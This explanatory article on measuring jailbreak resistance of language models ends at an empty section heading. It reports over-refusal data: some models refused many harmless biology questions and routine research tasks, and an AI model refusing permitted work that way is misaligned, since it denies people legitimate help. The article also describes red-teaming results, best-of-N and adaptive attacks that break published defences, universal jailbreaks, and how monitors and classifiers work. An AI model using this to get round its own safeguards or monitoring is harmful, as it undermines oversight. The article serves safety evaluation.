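# Average-case jailbreak resistance and worst-case misuse risk

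## What do average-case and worst-case jailbreak resistance mean?

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. Users have found ways around this training, and developers publish test results on how well their safeguards resist such attempts. This is called jailbreak resistance, and it can be average-case or worst-case. Average-case resistance is how often the safeguards hold over a fixed set of prompts, or over ordinary users. Worst-case resistance is how well they hold against the most capable attacker considered, who may search for a weakness.

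Launch announcements usually include an average-case figure. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an outside partner had sent the model harmful single-message requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even with any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks added. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model had a refusal rate of 91.5% on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Critics of such figures answer that a terrorist needs only one jailbreak that works, and will keep looking for it after the first refusal. The usual reply is that a working jailbreak is of little use to someone whom the developer catches using it.

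### Refusals and jailbreaks

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines. Anthropic publishes a similar measure, the harmless response rate, which counts every reply that does not advance the requested harm, including replies that steer the user towards something safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September update of Fable 5, reports a rate of 94.67% for the model on its own, over prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. A model that refused everything would score 100% and be useless, so the same set of tests includes sensitive but legitimate questions. Fable 5.1 on its own declined none of those.

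A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that unblocks most of the harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking. Breadth matters because serious attacks take many steps. Someone with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and then has to find another jailbreak for the next. Anthropic points out in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step. The scale also includes uplift (how much the model adds to what an attacker could do by other available means), the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily other people could get hold of the technique.

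The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that obtain the forbidden output. This rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model may fail to refuse and still give an answer too vague or wrong to be useful. Testers also define an attempt differently, as a single message in some tests and a session of several hundred messages in others.

### The average and the worst case

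Let f(x) be the probability that the safeguards fail on prompt x. Average-case resistance is one minus the mean of f(x) over a test set. Worst-case resistance is one minus the largest f(x) among all the prompts that a given attacker could find with the time, money and number of attempts available. If the safeguards always block 999 of the 1,000 prompts in a test and never block the other one, average-case resistance is 99.9%, but worst-case resistance is zero for an attacker who can find that prompt and whose purpose it serves.

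A score averaged over jailbreak prompts still measures average-case resistance. OpenAI's 91.5%, for example, is a mean over prompts that were designed to defeat the model but chosen beforehand. Getting closer to the worst case requires an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to what the defence does. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times, is told when the safeguards have blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. Even if no attacker in such a test breaks the model, a better one might.

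A worst-case claim therefore has to specify the attacker. Someone with unlimited skill and patience could probably jailbreak any model now on sale. Anthropic wrote in a statement on access to Fable 5 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that somebody will probably find universal ones too. So the company's stated aim at the launch was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

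### The layers of a safeguard system

The model's refusals are the first of several defences, and developers rely on an attacker having to get past more than one. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe roughly this arrangement.

The developer first uses refusal training to teach the model to decline dangerous requests. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters. A system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before every conversation, can strengthen it.

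The next safeguard is classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. Anthropic's current design has two stages. A probe that needs very little compute screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anything suspicious goes to a stronger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, which helps it to recognise a jailbreak in progress. Anthropic estimates that this design adds about 1% to the computing required. When Fable 5 launched, a flagged request could go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, for an answer instead of being refused, and the user was told of the switch.

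A classifier that blocks only plainly dangerous requests will miss some dangerous ones. Setting its threshold to block doubtful requests as well catches more dangerous requests, but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the threshold to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin complicates any count of jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets a response to a request inside it has bypassed the classifier without reaching anything the developer was seriously trying to protect. Anthropic classes such a jailbreak as minor.

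Monitoring happens during or after the conversation. Automated systems or people review usage for patterns that no single message shows, such as a forbidden task that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces across many chats. This review requires records, and with Fable 5 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to models of that class, including traffic from business customers.

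The last layer is account-level enforcement, which targets the user instead of the single request through bans, identity checks and reports to the police. It can also affect the first layer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of doubtful requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people can send the same words and get different answers. Anthropic sorts customers before they start using the model. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two November 2026 products share one underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

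Developers also use rapid response, which means finding new jailbreaks after release and quickly updating the safeguards to block them.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Published percentages look alike and often describe different parts of this system.

| Figure | What the test contained | Safeguards it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 94.67% harmless responses, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Single harmful prompts in 16 policy areas | Refusal training alone |
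| 99.53% harmless responses, Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | The same areas, on the Claude.ai consumer service | Refusal training and a system prompt |
| 91.5% refusals, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber jailbreak tests | Chiefly refusal training, to which OpenAI credits the gain |
| Over 99% blocked, Fable 5 (Anthropic) | One technique that outside researchers had reported | A classifier trained to stop that technique |

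The first two rows show the same model without and with the system prompt. It gave harmful replies to 5.33% of the prompts without the system prompt and 0.47% with it. A business that builds on the model through Anthropic's API without writing its own safety instructions starts from the higher rate.

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers or the monitoring, so neither row reflects them. A single-message test could hardly have measured account-level enforcement anyway, because each prompt is sent once, with no history to check for patterns and no account to close. As a measure of catastrophic risk, the refusal rate is therefore wrong in two opposite ways. It omits defences that a real attacker would face, which makes the risk look higher, and it omits a real attacker's persistence, which makes the risk look lower. Readers can't tell from the rate alone which omission has the larger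 effect.

An average over many subjects also doesn't show which subject went wrong, so it can draw attention to a lesser problem and hide a more serious one. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, but most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs, which have no bearing on mass-casualty weapons. Typically the model declined the explicit request and then gave related practical detail, for example on injecting more safely. In longer conversations, Anthropic judged the model's results broadly comparable to those of its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, but worse in three areas, including biological weapons. It added that its production safeguards help to offset the decline.

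### Three kinds of user

How much average-case resistance matters depends on the user. The great majority of users want nothing harmful and experience the safeguards mainly as a nuisance. When Fable 5 launched, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including some that were entirely harmless.

A casual misuser asks for something forbidden, perhaps pastes in a jailbreak from the internet, and gives up after a refusal. Because this person makes only one or two attempts, the refusal rate is close to the right measure for them. The outside test of Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreaks approximates this behaviour fairly well.

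A determined misuse actor is a person or group with a harmful aim who will spend time and money on it and try repeatedly. Anthropic expects to face such people because criminals who could profit from cyberattacks have a reason to work at getting around the safeguards. These actors barely affect an average over users. A system whose safeguards failed against one user in a million would do very well on average, but that user might be the only one who posed a serious risk.

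Determined attackers are not necessarily skilled. Most people cannot devise a new attack on a language model, and a group that is serious about obtaining a weapon may be bad at prompting. Such a group depends on attacks that others have made public. Public attacks also shift the boundary between casual and determined users, because once somebody posts a working universal jailbreak, a person who would have given up after one refusal can use it until the developer blocks it.

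### The origin of the debate

The argument took its present shape in the winter of 2023–24, in an exchange between two AI safety researchers, Aidan O'Gara and Ryan Greenblatt. O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness, the ability of an AI system to withstand inputs designed to make it fail, could help prevent catastrophic misuse, and that many more people should work on it. His reasons were that future models might help terrorists make biological weapons, that models at the time did not reliably refuse harmful requests, and that many defences developed over ten years of research had been broken. He cited two attack methods from 2023, one of which drew harmful output from Anthropic's Claude 2 in 2.1% of attempts and the other in 61%. How safe the model looked therefore depended on which attack the tester chose. O'Gara did not expect robustness to be enough on its own. He also wanted developers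 to remove hazardous information from training data, and thought that a defence that stopped only some attackers was still worth having.

Greenblatt agreed that robust models would make misuse easier to prevent, but in January 2024 he described how a developer might prevent it without them. He mainly assumed that amateurs building a biological weapon would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and so at least hundreds of queries. The developer would have to catch only one of those to ban the user and call in the authorities. Several monitoring models would watch the traffic, and people would audit the most suspicious part of it. Attackers could not practise evading the monitors, because they would first learn that an attempt had failed when they were banned. O'Gara objected that automated monitors are also AI systems that attackers can fool. Both confined their case to models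 that stay on a developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control, where the developer cannot monitor or ban them.

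## What does a refusal rate say about an attacker who keeps trying?

Greenblatt's argument concerned an attacker who sends hundreds of queries, whereas a refusal rate describes the outcome of one. Suppose each attempt independently breaks the safeguards with probability p. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

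Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests on AI models, gives a recent value for p. In early December 2026, it listed a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed against GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model. With that value, the formula gives a 13% chance of success after ten attempts, 51% after 50, 76% after 100 and 99% after 327.

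If each attempt has a small probability p of success, an attacker needs about 0.69/p attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting the break rate from 1.4% to 0.14% raises the share of failed attacks only from 98.6% to 99.86%, but it raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance from 50 to 495. Small gains in an already high refusal rate therefore matter more than they appear to. However, they only delay a patient attacker, and how much the delay helps depends on whether anyone is monitoring the attempts.

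### When attempts are not independent

The 76% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If they aren't, the true figure could be higher or lower. The three imaginary models below all have an average break rate of 1.4%. For each model, an attacker picks one request at random from the test and makes 100 attempts at it.

| How the 1.4% average arises | Success after 1 attempt | Success after 100 attempts |
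|---|---|---|
| Every request breaks on 1.4% of attempts | 1.4% | 76% |
| 14% of requests break on one attempt in ten, the rest never | 1.4% | 14% |
| 1.4% of requests always break, the rest never | 1.4% | 1.4% |

If 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, repeating a request doesn't help the attacker. More generally, for a given average p, variation in p between requests lowers the chance that repeated attempts succeed, by Jensen's inequality, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p. The simple formula therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of success for an attacker who keeps making the same kind of attempt.

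That is limited reassurance, because someone whose request is among the 1.4% gets an answer on the first attempt. If the 1.4% is a share of wordings rather than requests, the attacker can also try a new random wording each time, and the chance of getting at least one answer in 100 attempts is again 76%.

Experiments on real models show the same pattern. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, on some older open-weight models. On Llama 2 13B Chat, raising the temperature hardly changed the success rate of a single attempt, but it left fewer prompts with no chance of producing a harmful answer. As a result, the success rate was very high when a prompt counted as broken if any of many attempts worked. Two models with the same single-attempt score can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to give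 a persistent user a harmful answer.

The attempts also have to differ. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text 100 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports this fault in one arm of its own experiments, where every stored response was genuine but all of them replicated a single attempt. As a check, it recommends dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

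The formula understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each refusal. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested automated attackers on 15 models, with the 60 most effective jailbreaks removed and only the ten least effective left. An attacker that chose among these ten without learning succeeded about 20% of the time, while attackers that used earlier results to choose the next one succeeded about 50% of the time.

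An attacker can also adapt during a conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with exchanges over several turns. Cisco reports that attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The two tests also ranked the models differently, so readers cannot simply scale up a single-prompt score to account for a persistent attacker.

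The value of p depends on the attacker as well as the model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models. More capable attackers did better, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A few early Llama models resisted better than their capability predicted, which the paper attributes to heavy safety training. The trend suggests that human attackers will find each new generation of models harder to break, and that a break rate measured today will be out of date for the same model once a stronger attacking model appears.

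### What a test with no successes can establish

Developers like to report that no attack in a test succeeded. Suppose that n independent attempts all failed. A true break rate of p would produce that result with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 100 failed attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, a break rate above about 3%, and 1,000 failed attempts rule out one above about 0.3%. (Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which gives 3.6% for 100 attempts.)

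If the break rate equals the bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did still has a 95% chance of success. To show with the same confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance, the testers need to make about 58 attempts, all of them unsuccessful, for every attempt the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 100 attempts, the testers need roughly 5,800.

Counting the attempts is also complicated. Testers who combine 30 jailbreaks with 100 requests make 3,000 attempts, but if the model detects all 30 jailbreaks by the same feature, those attempts provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones would.

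Above all, the bound holds only for attacks like those in the sample. Anthropic's outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no request under any of 30 public jailbreaks. This result bounds how well similar public jailbreaks could have worked in June 2026, but not how well a technique invented later might work. More attempts with the same 30 jailbreaks would not have changed that.

### How success grows with repeated sampling

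*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an attacker gains by retrying. The researchers sent 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, to a range of models up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unchanged. With the changes, it gave harmful answers to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

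We can test the simple formula against these numbers. If all the requests had been equally easy to break, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply a break rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and nearly every request would have been broken within 1,000 attempts. Yet 22% were still unbroken after 10,000. The requests must have varied widely in difficulty, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls somewhere between the extremes in the table above.

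Hughes and colleagues found that the growth roughly followed a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts and a and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by the same factor, about two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text prompts, but it underestimated the rate for the models with the highest final rates.

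Much of the attack's success was luck. Successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when they were sent again. Still, within 500 attempts, the random changes produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as sending the same text repeatedly. All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are of historical interest, but later researchers have studied the shape of the curve.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives that shape from the variation between requests. It assumes that each request has its own break rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the success rate is then approximately 1 − C·N^(−α), where C is a constant that depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests almost never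 break, so the success rate grows slowly. For example, with an average break rate of 1.4% and an α of 0.1, the success rate is about 24% after 100 attempts and 40% after 1,000. If attempts were independent and every request had the same 1.4% break rate, it would be 76% and almost 100%.

From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse with more attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, the attack with the lower success rate at the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They warn that the fitted numbers apply to one set of requests under one attack, and may change if either changes.

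Researchers disagree about how far such curves can be extrapolated. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found no clean power law. Halder and colleagues had reported in 2026 that success speeds up at very large N, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of the test sets. That is plausible, because once attacks have succeeded on nearly all of a set of 159 requests, the curve depends on the few that remain. There is therefore decent support for a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, but very little for one from 1,000 to a million.

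### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

A developer has a similar problem with its whole user base. A test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query i its own probability p_i of producing the forbidden output. The chance that at least one of n queries produces it is then 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n), which simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)^n when every query has the same probability p. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the output, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, although a tester who looked at any one of them would call it safe.

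A small test probably misses the most dangerous queries. To account for them, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query in the test produces harmful output, including queries that produced none on the first try. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the sample grows. On a suitable scale the rise is close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger samples.

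The tests used requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances on several Claude models. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method's forecasts of the riskiest single query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a more conventional statistical model. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

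Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence because that takes little compute, but a real attacker would accept many other answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers, and their predictions of when the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. The more serious limitation is that the method assumes future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they say real attackers might. Their forecasts are therefore better suited to a very large number of ordinary users than to one expert.

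### Fixed tests against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on adaptive attackers. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. Some attacks were automated searches that improved with feedback, and others came from more than 500 people in an online contest. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

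Defences that stopped almost all the attacks in a fixed test often let through almost all the adaptive ones. Two defences that added text to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set and more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a defence that relied on extra training, the figure rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detection systems, three failed against more than 90% of attacks and the best failed against 71%. Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker. One defence let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker had full details.

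People still did better than software. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The human result pools the efforts of 500 people who shared a prize fund, so it doesn't show how often a single attacker would succeed.

There are other reasons not to apply these percentages directly to misuse of a commercial chatbot. Many of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads. The researchers also gave their attackers large computing budgets, did not ban them, and in some tests let them see a detector's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how hard it was to break.

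The study does establish that a near-zero result on a fixed set of attacks is almost no evidence of worst-case resistance. Nasr and colleagues explain that defenders often design or train a system using known attacks, so a test made of known attacks mostly measures how well the system has learned them. The researchers still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attackers, whose attacks resemble those in a fixed test.

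### Gray Swan's tracker

The Frontier Hazard Tracker is one of the better current sources of average-case figures, because Gray Swan runs the same private tests on models from many developers. Its chemical and biological safeguard tests cover 54 models. The score is the "chance of a break within one attempt". The attacks include single messages and longer exchanges, so one attempt can be a whole conversation. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formula for independent attempts to scores from November 2026.

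| Model and subject | Break rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Chance after 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 50 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 24 | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 12 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 11 | 99.8% |

These calculated values are too high for someone who repeats the same sort of attack on a single request, because requests differ in difficulty, and they may be too low for someone who learns from earlier attempts. Still, they show that the gap between 1.4% and 6.2% matters little to an attacker who has time for several hundred attempts, unless the developer notices the attempts.

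Gray Swan collects its attacks through public contests called the Arena. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, across 24 models. Contestants could adapt their attacks as they went. The benchmark reuses inventive attacks from such contests, but it tests a new model on a set prepared beforehand.

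Another Arena tally counts every user message as an attempt, so it is hard to compare with the benchmark. It records 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would succeed within a few hundred messages. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Many of the others may have given up early, so the tally cannot separate skill from persistence. Either way, the 2.8% average does not describe how often a typical contestant or a successful one breaks a model.

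### BioTIER

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, took a simpler approach and asked models dangerous questions directly, with no jailbreak. The test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and consists of 542 prompts by 15 experts with doctorates. The experts sorted them into three tiers of risk:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers a narrow set of the most dangerous subjects, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse these to general users.
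- Biomedical DURC (149 prompts) covers dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that others could misuse. A model should refuse these to the public but could answer them for verified scientists.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) contains harmless questions, including some that sound close to dangerous ones. A model should answer all of them.

SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. It counted blocks by a developer's filters as refusals, so unlike Anthropic's harmless response rates, the scores can reflect classifiers as well as the model's own training. Refusal rates on dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. SecureBio counted any substantive answer against a model, even an incomplete or inaccurate one, so the scores measure how often a model will discuss a subject but not how much its answers would help.

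The failures clustered by theme. For the four best models, one theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts they failed to refuse. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Someone asking about it would usually need only one attempt, whatever the model's overall score, while a question on another theme might take many.

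A score for a single model also doesn't account for attackers who switch to another model. In BioTIER, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts in at least four of its ten tries, and adding five more models raised the total, counted the same way, only to 388. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, likewise predicts that an attacker refused by one model will try several others. How much this matters depends on how capable the permissive models are, since a model that answers may lack the knowledge to be useful.

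### What averages measure well

Average-case figures are still useful for assessing the risk from casual misuse. BioTIER's direct questions are close to what a casual misuser would type.

Averages are also the right measure for harms that add up request by request, such as fraudulent messages or harassment. If people send a million harmful requests and 1.4% succeed, the expected number of harmful answers is 14,000. This holds whether the successes are scattered at random or concentrated on a few subjects, because the expected total depends only on the average. But the chance of at least one success depends on the whole distribution, so in the first table it ranges from 1.4% to 76% for the same 1.4% average. Halving the average would halve the expected number of scams, but may not reduce a terrorist's chance of getting an answer to the request that matters most to them.

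Wrongful refusals are another harm that adds up across ordinary users. Most models answered more than 98% of BioTIER's harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused more of the dangerous questions than any other model, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes were mainly on questions near the boundary between harmless and dangerous. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* covers longer research tasks, 61 routine and 46 with a concealed biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the systems refused legitimate work at least as often as hazardous work, which a count of successful jailbreaks would not show.

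Finally, because a fixed set of prompts doesn't adapt, it is poorly suited to imitating an adaptive attacker but well suited to detecting changes in a model. When Marshall and colleagues repeated BioTIER on four models within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate held steady. Gemini's filters accounted for none of its refusals in the first run and nearly all of them in the second, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier.

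SecureBio has since begun regular tracking, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80% over about a month. A figure measured on launch day can therefore be wrong within weeks, even for a user who makes a single attempt.

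Repeated testing can also find a fault in one layer of the safeguards that is masked by another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, earlier models had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. An attacker who got past the classifiers would therefore have met few refusals from that version. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every version had refused every request, so testing only with those safeguards on would have missed the fault.

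## How hard are today's models to break?

Some testers measure how much money, time or skill a determined attacker needs to break a model, rather than how many attempts succeed. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, because an attacker can reuse it for every step of a long project.

### Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the classifiers Anthropic uses today. The team wrote a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model then produced examples of both, and the team used these to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the protected model writes them. The team aimed to stop universal jailbreaks in particular, reasoning that someone without scientific training can't check a model's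 answers and so needs detailed, reliable answers to nearly every question.

A prototype model guarded by a classifier did well in a two-month test. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one. Nobody got answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give. One entry seemed to succeed, but the team traced it to a bug in the surrounding software that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier flagged its answer. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

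Anthropic then built a version that it could afford to run and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these prompts worked on the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers on. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing cost.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by these classifiers for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Together, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

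The same kind of system blocked over 95% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, but in a challenge, an attacker found a universal jailbreak within a week. Both results can hold because the block rate is an average over prepared prompts, while the challenge result depended on the best of 339 adaptive attackers.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

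### Later versions of the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the original design with three successors. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. In the table below, a jailbreak is serious if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and universal if it does so for all eight.

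| Version | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty programme |
| Production version, with a probe of the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | None |

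The rate of serious jailbreaks fell from 19 per million attempts to 5, but these rates are based on small counts. If the production version had been as easy to break as the original, testers would have expected 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The counts are too small to show any difference between the production version and the two before it. There is firmer evidence that the classifiers came to need less computing power and inconvenience users less. The production version needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the second version in the table, and it flagged only 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic.

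The bounty results for the third version also overstated its resistance to jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The AI Security Institute's record

The longest independent record of jailbreak testing comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with developers to attack their safeguards. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

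Some systems had become much harder to break, however. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second, which had extra defences. That is about 40 times as long, although the comparison covers only two models. Once found, the attacks worked about equally well, on 98% of requests for the first model and 89% for the second.

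The seven-hour figure is also for one of the best-defended subjects. On a single model, the testers needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes to find one for another kind of harmful request. Two recent models from different companies took 30 minutes and five hours to break on the same subject. An open-weight model took 20 minutes.

These differences help explain why public accounts of jailbreaking disagree so much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, the group that plays the attacker, wrote that developers often report that a new model is very robust, and people on social media soon post harmful output from it. Both can be right, because the developer may have focused on a narrow set of subjects and the posts may concern others. A post that shares neither the method nor the full answer is an unverified claim, and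 even a genuine one may reveal nothing about the model's defences against biological misuse.

AISI credits the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. Across models attacked in a public contest, a standard measure of capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues, using automated attackers, found stronger support for the idea that models become safer as they become more capable, but they compared the target's capability with the attacker's, while AISI compared only the targets.

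More recent news from AISI gives little reason to think the problem is nearly solved. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story, reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. This isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, because the subjects differ and getting hacking advice may not amount to a universal jailbreak, but it doesn't suggest that the time needed has kept multiplying.

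Davies calls time a rough metric. AISI's figures are hours of work by specialists, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer. Automation could weaken that protection, because someone with a working tool needs computing power more than skill.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

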